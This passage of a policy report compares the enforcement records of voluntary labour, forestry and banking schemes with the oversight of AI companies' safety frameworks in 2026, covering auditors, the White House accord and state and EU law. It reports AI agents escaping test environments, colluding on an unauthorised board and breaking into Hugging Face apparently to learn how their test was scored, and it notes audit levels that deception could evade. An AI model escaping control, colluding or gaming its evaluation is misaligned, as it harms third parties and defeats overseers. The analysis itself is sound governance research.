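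A complaint procedure works only if people know about it and can use it without being punished. MSI Integrity found that 27 of the 40 schemes had one, but only ten gave information about it online in a language other than English. Six offered complainants any formal help, and seven disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints. Only three had rules requiring them to consult the people harmed when deciding on a remedy.

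The 2017 database found complaints procedures in only 18 of 45 schemes, even though it counted procedures that offered no remedy. Some schemes may have added procedures by 2020, or the researchers may have classified them differently. By either count, at least 13 schemes had no complaints procedure.

Fear of reprisals also weakens ordinary inspections. MSI Integrity checked the monitoring rules of the ten oldest and ten newest schemes and found that none dealt with the full range of obstacles to speaking up, such as retaliation or the lack of an independent interpreter. Most schemes did not require unannounced audits.

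The people affected also have little say in how the schemes work. As in the 2017 database, few schemes in the 2020 study (13%) gave them seats on the governing body, and none gave them a majority. Fewer than half of the schemes in the database involved them in any activity, even as interviewees. Including them could help a scheme find problems. For example, a board that includes garment workers might notice sooner that nobody uses its complaints form because the form is in English.

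### Penalties

A penalty has to outweigh what the company saves by doing nothing. If there is a one in 20 chance that a scheme will discover a company's missing fire doors and punish it, the penalty has to cost more than $2 million to make a $100,000 repair the cheaper choice. More inspections and better complaints procedures raise that chance, so penalties can be lighter in schemes that have them.

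MSI Integrity found that a member who disputes a finding can cause long delays, even where a scheme has the power to penalise members. GNI's special review, for instance, has no maximum length. Expulsion also leaves the scheme with one fewer member and usually less income, so a board has reasons to avoid it.

The four regimes differ considerably in what happens after an assessment.

| Regime | What it publishes | Who can complain | Heaviest penalty | Has it used the penalty? |
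|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Network Initiative | A finding on each company; most cases are anonymous | Anyone, but it forwards the complaint to the company | Expulsion | No known case; all 30 findings in four completed cycles were favourable |
| Fair Labor Association | Factory reports with violations and repair plans | Anyone, about a member's supplier | Ending membership | In the Russell Athletic case it went only as far as a review |
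| Forest Stewardship Council | A summary of each forest audit | Anyone can send an allegation, which it may investigate | Cutting ties with a whole corporate group | Yes, for example with HS Timber Group |
| Equator Principles | Banks' annual reports, with project names if clients consent | People affected can complain to the project; the central office does not handle complaints about loans | Removal from the list | No known removal over a harmful project; the 2010 rules covered missing reports |

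FSC has the clearest record of using its heaviest penalty, and it also controls a label that companies can lose for all their forests or just one. GNI has no label to withdraw, and few people choose an email service because its owner belongs to GNI. Expulsion would probably bring a technology company little more than bad publicity.

### Has the experiment failed?

MSI Integrity concluded that it has. Its report groups the evidence under six findings:

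1. The schemes have been influential, with more than 10,000 companies taking part, but their influence and credibility are declining.
2. They strengthen corporate power, because they leave out the people affected and rely on NGOs that lack the money and votes to challenge companies.
3. Many of their standards are weak or narrow. Of eight prominent supply-chain schemes, only one required a living wage by a fixed date, and only two explicitly recognised the need for responsible purchasing by brands.
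4. Their methods for detecting abuses and enforcing standards are inadequate.
5. They do not give victims an effective remedy.
6. There is little evidence that they protect people. Only five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effects on those people in the previous five years.

MSI Integrity still considers the schemes useful for learning and for building trust between companies and their critics. But it thinks they work only while a company is willing to change, and that governments need to regulate companies that are not. Its director, Amelia Evans, told the Guardian that the schemes had "become captured and dominated by corporations".

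Bennett Freeman, who co-founded GNI and served on the FLA's early board, called this verdict premature. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published the reply in a joint blog series with MSI Integrity. The argument is Freeman's own, and the clinic was not a neutral publisher. *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool* reports that MSI Integrity began at the clinic, whose staff and students helped research and write the report.

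Freeman accepts many of the criticisms. The FLA has no trade unions on its board, and people wrongly assume that GNI covers free expression and privacy in general, when it deals only with government demands. Freeman also concedes that it is hard to show that the schemes directly improve anything. But they were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and each was supposed to be only "an initial baseline". On this view, the schemes need to be repaired, and new laws, litigation and pressure from unions and investors are needed as well.

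Much of this disagreement is about purpose. MSI Integrity asks whether a worker or internet user can rely on a scheme when a company behaves badly, while Freeman asks whether the schemes improved on what existed before. Both could be right, and both want more regulation.

Freeman and MSI Integrity disagree on one matter of fact: whether the schemes hold companies to account. Freeman says that GNI, the FLA and two similar schemes have "highly developed accountability mechanisms" that compel companies to show their work to NGOs and other members. The procedures are elaborate, but GNI's unbroken run of favourable findings and the FLA's blank record on union rights in Guatemala support MSI Integrity's view. Companies answered to other members, but this seldom had consequences for them.

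MSI Integrity's evidence doesn't establish that the schemes "failed", though. Most of its figures describe written rules, and the absence of impact studies doesn't prove that the schemes had no impact. To show that they achieved nothing, researchers would need to know what the same companies would have done without them. FSC's record with large mammals in central Africa suggests that some schemes may do good.

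### The Bangladesh Accord

MSI Integrity contrasts these schemes with agreements that workers help design and can legally enforce. The 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh is a well-documented example of a binding agreement between brands and unions.

On 24 April 2013, a building in Dhaka that housed clothing factories, Rana Plaza, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Clean Clothes Campaign (2017), a labour rights group, says industry auditors had repeatedly inspected the factories there, as they had almost every other site of a mass-fatality disaster in Bangladesh's garment industry.

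Before Rana Plaza collapsed, campaigners had been asking brands to sign a binding safety agreement. Gap helped shape the text but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. After the collapse, more than 200 brands joined the Accord.

Suppose an Accord engineer finds a factory without a working fire alarm. The factory gets a corrective action plan and pays for the repair, and engineers return to check the work. Anyone can look up the factory by name on the Accord's website, download the plan and see whether it is behind schedule. If the owner refuses to make the factory safe, the brands must stop buying from it.

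Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, if a brand ignores its own duties, the unions can take it to a steering committee, which must decide by majority vote within 21 days. Either side can then appeal to an arbitrator, whose decision is final and enforceable by a court in the brand's home country.

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used this clause against two brands in 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the arbitrators took until September 2017, 14 months after the first claim, to confirm that they could hear the cases. Both brands settled over the next few months, before the hearing on whether they had broken the agreement. IndustriALL reported that one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund supporting garment workers.

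The repair money came to about $13,000 per factory at most, while one Bangladeshi factory owner reports spending $96,000 on a pump. The cases probably mattered more as a warning to other brands. However, the two brands accused of letting repairs fall behind could settle anonymously because the arbitrators kept their names confidential, even though the Accord names factories that fall behind.

Poor drafting of the arbitration clause may have added to the delay. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, a post by an arbitration lawyer, said the clause would have benefited from a quick expert review. In the 2016 cases, the parties had to agree on the rules and the legal seat. The 2018 Accord resolved some of these questions by naming The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

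### What the Accord repaired

The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the inspections in 2020 and publishes the results every quarter. According to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), by 30 June 2026 it had recorded 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories and confirmed that 81% of the hazards had been fixed.

Some serious hazards are repaired at rates well below that average. The RMG Sustainability Council reported that by the end of March, factories had corrected 92% of electrical hazards but only 54% of problems with fire alarms and 52% of those with sprinklers and other fire suppression systems. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* found that only 665 of about 1,800 factories had fixed every hazard from their first inspection. New factories keep joining, so not all have had 13 years to do the work, but many have had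 a long time.

Factories responded more impressively to dangerous boilers. By the end of March, inspectors had found critical faults in 531 boilers, and every one of these findings had led to action. Factories had repaired 59% of the boilers, temporarily shut down 26% pending repair and permanently closed the other 15%.

Workers have also filed more than 4,000 safety complaints. Earlier updates published with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* list the remedies, including reinstatement, maternity pay, and compensation for injuries and deaths. In November 2025 the Accord announced that it would begin accepting complaints about wages and other subjects, but by February 2026 it had put the expansion on hold.

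### Why the Accord could compel repairs

*Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (Croucher, Houssart and colleagues, 2018) argues that the Accord's legal force was the crucial part of its success. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the unions' share in running the Accord and the brands' duty to drop unsafe suppliers, as well as its legal force.

A rival programme's results make it harder to credit the Accord's success to legal force alone. Some North American brands formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no unions among its signatories. The Financial Express reports that the Alliance's 600 factories had completed 90% of their corrective work when it closed in 2018. The two groups worked in the same industry after the same disaster, so the Accord's presence may have pushed the Alliance to do more. Still, the 90% figure is some evidence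 that determined buyers can get many repairs done without giving unions the right to take them to arbitration.

An experiment in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) supports this. In the experiment, 29 clothing companies enforced a Bangladeshi law requiring factories to have safety committees, at factories chosen at random from a group of 84. Enforcement improved both compliance and measures of safety. However, the experiment tested buyer pressure on a fairly cheap requirement, and factory owners may resist much harder when asked for an expensive repair, such as installing sprinklers.

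The conditions were unusually favourable. A disaster had made inaction embarrassing for brands worldwide, and those brands controlled a large share of the factories' income. The International Accord, which now runs programmes in both Bangladesh and Pakistan, says its 300 signatories buy about $26 billion of goods a year from the two countries. A factory that loses several of these customers at once may not survive. Engineers can also check an alarm, as they can a pollution reading, with little room for disagreement.

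Factory owners have since gained more influence. Brands, unions and manufacturers each hold six seats on the board of the RMG Sustainability Council, according to the International Accord. Mohammad Hatem, president of a manufacturers' association, sits on the board and owns a factory still awaiting the Council's clearance. Hatem objects to installing sprinklers in a 77-foot building when the limit is 75 feet. He told The Financial Express that the board had recently barred inspectors from adding new findings after three inspections.

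Some of the owners' complaints are fair, such as having to wait months for inspectors to return. But a fourth inspection can reveal a real hazard, and a rule against recording it would protect the owner and endanger the workers. If Hatem describes the rule correctly, the standard weakened after the inspected companies objected, which is one sign of capture.

### The exit problem

A scheme can demand only as much from a company as membership is worth to the company. If staying would cost a company $5 million a year and leaving would cost it $1 million in lost business and reputation, the company will leave. Whether a company leaves or is expelled, the scheme loses whatever influence it had over the company, including its right to inspect.

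The 2017 database report could not determine whether sanctions had led members to improve or had encouraged them to leave. MSI Integrity later reported that some members withdraw when they don't want to deal with abuses. The American banks that left the Equator Principles, whatever their reasons, showed how easily a large member can leave.

Outsiders can make it more expensive for a company to leave a scheme. Universities did this to Russell Athletic by cutting its licences, and buyers do it to timber companies by insisting on the FSC label. Loan contracts under the Equator Principles similarly discourage borrowers from leaving.

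The Accord's contract binds a brand for a fixed term, so a brand that loses interest before the term ends can still face a claim. But it can decline to sign the next contract. According to IndustriALL, four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they would not sign the Pakistan agreement that took effect in January 2026. The current Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

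Factories can also stop being covered by the Accord. If signatory brands stop buying from an unsafe factory, its workers lose the inspections and the complaints procedure, and the factory may find customers who don't ask about fire safety. Other factories were never covered. When a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur district of Dhaka killed at least 16 people, the International Accord said that, to its knowledge, no signatory brand had listed either site.

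Law can prevent most of these exits, because a factory can't opt out of a building code. The polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit audits whether or not they liked the auditor. But someone also has to enforce the law, and the brands took on inspecting Bangladesh's factories because the government wasn't doing it well enough.

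## Who checks the safety commitments of AI companies now?

AI companies still write most of their own safety rules. As of December 2026, outsiders often test the companies' models but have far fewer chances to check whether the companies follow their safety frameworks. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, but they have set no date for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. California can fine the largest developers for breaking their frameworks, and the European Union can investigate them, but neither requires an outsider to review compliance.

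### Testing a model and reviewing a company

Suppose a company's framework requires biologists to spend four weeks trying to make each new model help them design a dangerous virus. A rival is about to launch, so managers cut the four weeks to one. The biologists find nothing alarming, and the company releases the model. An outside tester could ask the model the same questions and get the same result. Someone would have to see the test schedule or talk to the biologists to discover that the company broke its promise.

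Outsiders who work with AI companies mostly test models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outsiders. Some of these outsiders check tests the company has already run, and others apply their own methods. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has designed tasks to measure whether a model can do AI research on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developers. Companies also bring in specialists, such as biosecurity experts, to help design their internal tests.

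Checking a company's own tests comes closest to a compliance review. The assessor may ask whether the tests met the company's internal requirements and whether the results justify its conclusions. For example, if a model falls just below a danger threshold, the assessor might rerun the decisive tests. An assessor may also examine the whole argument for releasing a model. OpenAI has begun to write such arguments as "safety cases", according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

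The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these reviews have limits. Documents describe how a company meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. An assessor who relied only on documents could make the same mistake as a Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessor who reads a company's policy on government demands but never speaks to the local office.

According to the Forum, the company decides when to involve outsiders and how deeply they look, and gives them only the minimum information they need. There are good security reasons to limit the information, but doing so also lets the company decide what is necessary. The Forum adds that few organisations can do the work and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Its account does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance.

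### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic made the clearest promise of a compliance review. In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it committed to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. This would have been a process review like those GNI uses.

The third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. In certain circumstances, outside experts will see these reports with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of the company's reasoning. This review could expose a weak argument for releasing a model, but it is closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review.

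Other companies have promised less. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company works with outside testers if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company may use external evaluators if it needs more evidence of how close a model is to a danger threshold. Both provisions concern the model and let the company decide whether to involve outsiders. In the hypothetical case, neither would require the company to show anyone its test schedule.

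### The White House accord

The White House turned to auditors after AI models repeatedly escaped their developers' control. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

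On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The name therefore does not imply that the accord covers only future machines. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

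The text takes up one page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
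3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, an auditor would examine the company's controls, and directors who do not run the safety work would hear the results. Large companies already use a similar arrangement for their financial accounts. The accord's structure is more complete than the optional model testing in most frameworks.

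The accord's main weakness is enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine. Expertise is scarce, but the accord still asks companies to hire outsiders.

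The signatories disagree somewhat about how much they have achieved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

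The government's AI task force soon went beyond the accord. In October it told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this instruction to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force also commissioned a report on risks including the control of AI models and accountability for them. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work, which should end around mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

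### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the task force met the six companies. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, is now listed in xAI's place.) According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to convene an independent board committee by that date to review compliance.

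These promises cover some of the six links in an assessment regime much better than others.

| Link | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Minimum internal standards by 31 January | What the standards must contain, and whether they will be the same at every company |
| Assessor | An external auditor by 31 December | Who is qualified, who approves the auditor and how long the contract lasts |
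| Access to evidence | No published terms | Which files, staff and models the auditor will see |
| Determination | A board committee reviews compliance | Whether the auditor also gives a verdict |
| Publication | A timetable for safety controls | Whether anyone outside will see the audit's results |
| Consequence | The board committee sees that problems are fixed | What happens if it does not |

The dates fall in an awkward order. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The board committee may then meet before the auditor has found anything, because the audit's only deadline is for hiring the auditor. A committee that met on 31 January could confirm that a team and an auditor existed, but would probably know little about how well the controls worked.

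The wording also leaves the auditor's job unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. But the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", and a company could satisfy that description by hiring a model tester. The board committee will review compliance with the accord, which is not the same as compliance with the company's own framework. In the hypothetical case, the managers who cut four weeks of biology tests to one would be caught only if the company had put the four weeks into its new internal standards or if the auditor chose to check the length of the tests.

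*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the "critical areas" the controls must cover have not yet been defined, and that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. A single channel could help the companies agree on a common standard, which they have said they will meet regularly to develop. But the Forum belongs to the industry. The Fair Labor Association and the Forest Stewardship Council at least give outside groups a vote on the rules, while the accord does not.

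The closest parallel among the older regimes is the Equator Principles, under which each bank arranges its own review. But a bank must still publish an annual report and can lose its place on the list if it does not.

### What the law requires

Three laws go further than the accord in some respects, though none makes an outside compliance review a routine duty.

| Law | Provision on outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
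|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved before a release | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
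| EU code of practice | Signatories use independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosures to California's | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act matters most for the frameworks. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

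This turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. If the hypothetical company were in California and its published framework included the four weeks of tests, its managers would have broken the law by cutting them short. But the attorney general would have to find out, and no outside reviewer has to examine the test schedule. A company that uses no third parties can meet its duty by saying so. The maximum fine is also small for companies as large as OpenAI, which has been seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, as Basu reports. A public finding that OpenAI broke the law could cost it far more than the fine, however.

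The law also gives the state information through incident reports and whistleblowers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to certain people, including the attorney general. These provisions work somewhat like the older schemes' complaints procedures.

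The European Union has the strongest powers of access. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An auditor hired under the accord has only the access that the company grants.

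The code of practice gives companies one way to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They also regularly assess whether they have followed their own frameworks and record any failures, but they can conduct this compliance review themselves. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies still have to obey the Act.

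New York's law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. There is no equivalent federal law. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump opposes legislation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

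This was effectively a case review, and it produced far more detail than GNI has published about any single government demand. Within about a month, METR published findings that named the company, counted the agents and drew conclusions about their motives. But the agents had left traces mostly in OpenAI's systems, so METR depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence. OpenAI had an unusual reason to cooperate, because the victim was another company and the break-in was already known. Outsiders might never have investigated a failure that stayed inside OpenAI's own network.

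METR's investigation was also about the agents, not about whether OpenAI's managers had acted responsibly. The evidence on the managers came from a leak. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on company emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing, and found that staff concerns about security had gone unheeded months before the break-in. A compliance reviewer with access to those emails could have raised the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. The public learned of the warnings only on 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord.

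Courts may now reveal more. A legal group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI, alleging that the break-in violated a California computer fraud law and arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence. In November California also sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If the cases go ahead, judges can order OpenAI to hand over documents that it could refuse to give a voluntary auditor. But litigation is slow, and it starts only after somebody has been harmed.

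### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

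Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements, because OpenAI holds the messages and conducted the investigation. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since an employee can give an evaluator information that the evaluator has no need or permission to see. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to punish an employee for being candid with an evaluator.

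The effect on future assessments may be the same whoever is right. An auditor needs staff to explain the events behind the documents, and an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may say less. At Russell Athletic's factory in Honduras, interviews that managers could monitor produced much weaker evidence than interviews elsewhere. California's whistleblower protection may not help much, because it covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator.

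### Anthropic changes its promise

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic removed these unilateral commitments, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers might set the pace of AI development.

That argument has some merit, because a pause by one company might do little good if its rivals carried on. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the original promise. In November more than a thousand people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision.

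Anthropic wrote the old standard, decided to replace it and wrote the new one. Because it publishes its policy, outsiders could compare the two versions line by line, which they cannot do with the rules of many companies. But they could not stop the change or observe the discussions that led to it.

A compliance review would not have helped either. A reviewer who examined Anthropic in March 2026 would have checked it against the new text and might have found full compliance. SB 53 also leaves a large developer free to lower its own standard, as long as it publishes any material change to its framework within 30 days and explains its reasons. By contrast, timber companies hold only a third of the vote on changes to the Forest Stewardship Council's rules.

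### The government's own testers

The US government could in principle provide the independence that company-hired auditors lack. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, which uses the centre's former name. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system under which companies can submit models up to 30 days before release (PPC Land, 2026). Testing models would not show whether a company had followed its framework.

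The public sees very little of the work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. The White House has refused to publish the framework it uses to evaluate models, though it reviewed the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). Some secrecy may protect national security, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are demanding.

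The centre's independence is in doubt too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

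Closer ties to the White House could make the centre more effective, because the government has power over AI companies when it chooses to use it. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to improve their security before they returned. No scheme in forestry, clothing or banking has been able to stop a product so quickly.

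But the White House also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and Trump has presented the accord as evidence that the industry can govern itself. A tester that reports to the White House may find it harder to announce that a leading company's model is unsafe. The companies control which early models the centre sees, and if it did find one unsafe, the White House could influence what it said and the public might not learn that it had tested the model at all.

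## How should reviews of AI safety frameworks be designed in light of this record?

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but they have not published what those auditors will examine or report. Researchers have proposed two designs, both far more detailed than the White House accord. Homewood and colleagues propose reviewing whether a company follows its own safety framework, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit of the company's safety and security. The record of older schemes suggests that both designs give too little weight to who chooses the reviewer, and that a review of a handful of cases will usually miss a rare but dangerous breach.

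### A compliance review

Homewood and colleagues expect a compliance review to help in several ways. Staff tend to follow rules more carefully when they expect an audit, and may tell a reviewer about a problem they have kept from their managers. The board would learn whether the safety team is doing what it says. Some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, judge acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so evidence that competitors keep their safety commitments could reduce the pressure on these companies to relax their own safeguards.

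A review can also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. They suggest letting reviewers read sensitive files only in secure rooms and recording every file they open. Fees and staff time would burden small companies most, because some costs are the same however narrow the review.

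Wrong results are a harder problem. A reviewer could be lenient and clear a company that is breaking its rules, or make a mistake that damages a company that is following them. Many promises are also too vague to check. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the company "may" ask outside experts for input before a final decision, so the company would comply whether or not it asked. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with ones that require the company to consult an expert when a particular event occurs. Staff may also keep quiet because they worry about confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October has probably increased that fear.

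The paper leaves the design to each company and sketches three levels of ambition.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also day-to-day messages, system logs and tests of the model |
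| How the reviewer judges | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of specific checks | Against a detailed list of checks |
| What the company discloses | That a review took place | The overall result to the public; a summary to customers, industry bodies and government | A summary to the public; detailed results to the others |
| What follows a breach | No delay to any release | Delay of certain steps until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
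| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but have never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues also found gaps in consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, so they favour pairing an accounting firm with experts. They also advise against a reviewer that sells the company other services, such as model evaluations, but the firms that know frontier models best are often already testing them.

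The choice of checks matters as much as the choice of firm. If a framework calls for "thorough" tests, a reviewer can argue either way about whether one week was enough. A specific check, which auditors call a control, might be that biologists test each model for at least 20 working days and that nobody can approve the release before they file their report. A reviewer can say yes or no to whether the company met that control. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls and could write easy ones.

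Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the two less demanding levels in a first review. The minimalist version would give the public even less information than the Equator Principles, whose banks publish an annual report. A reviewer who saw only organisation charts and board minutes probably wouldn't learn how long the biologists spent on their tests.

Even at the higher levels, the company hires the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that a company could decide where it fell short by choosing the findings it agrees with. Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can similarly reject an assessor's recommendations if they explain why. An AI company that wants to release a model next week has a much stronger reason to disagree with its reviewer than a company undergoing a GNI assessment does.

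### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would therefore cover both compliance and adequacy. Some of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended AI behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or its product might be secure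 while the model's files are easy to steal. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) applies some of its rules to whole corporate groups for a similar reason.

To show how much confidence a finding deserves, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, some key staff | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
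| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training of models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
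| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also checks on the hardware, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

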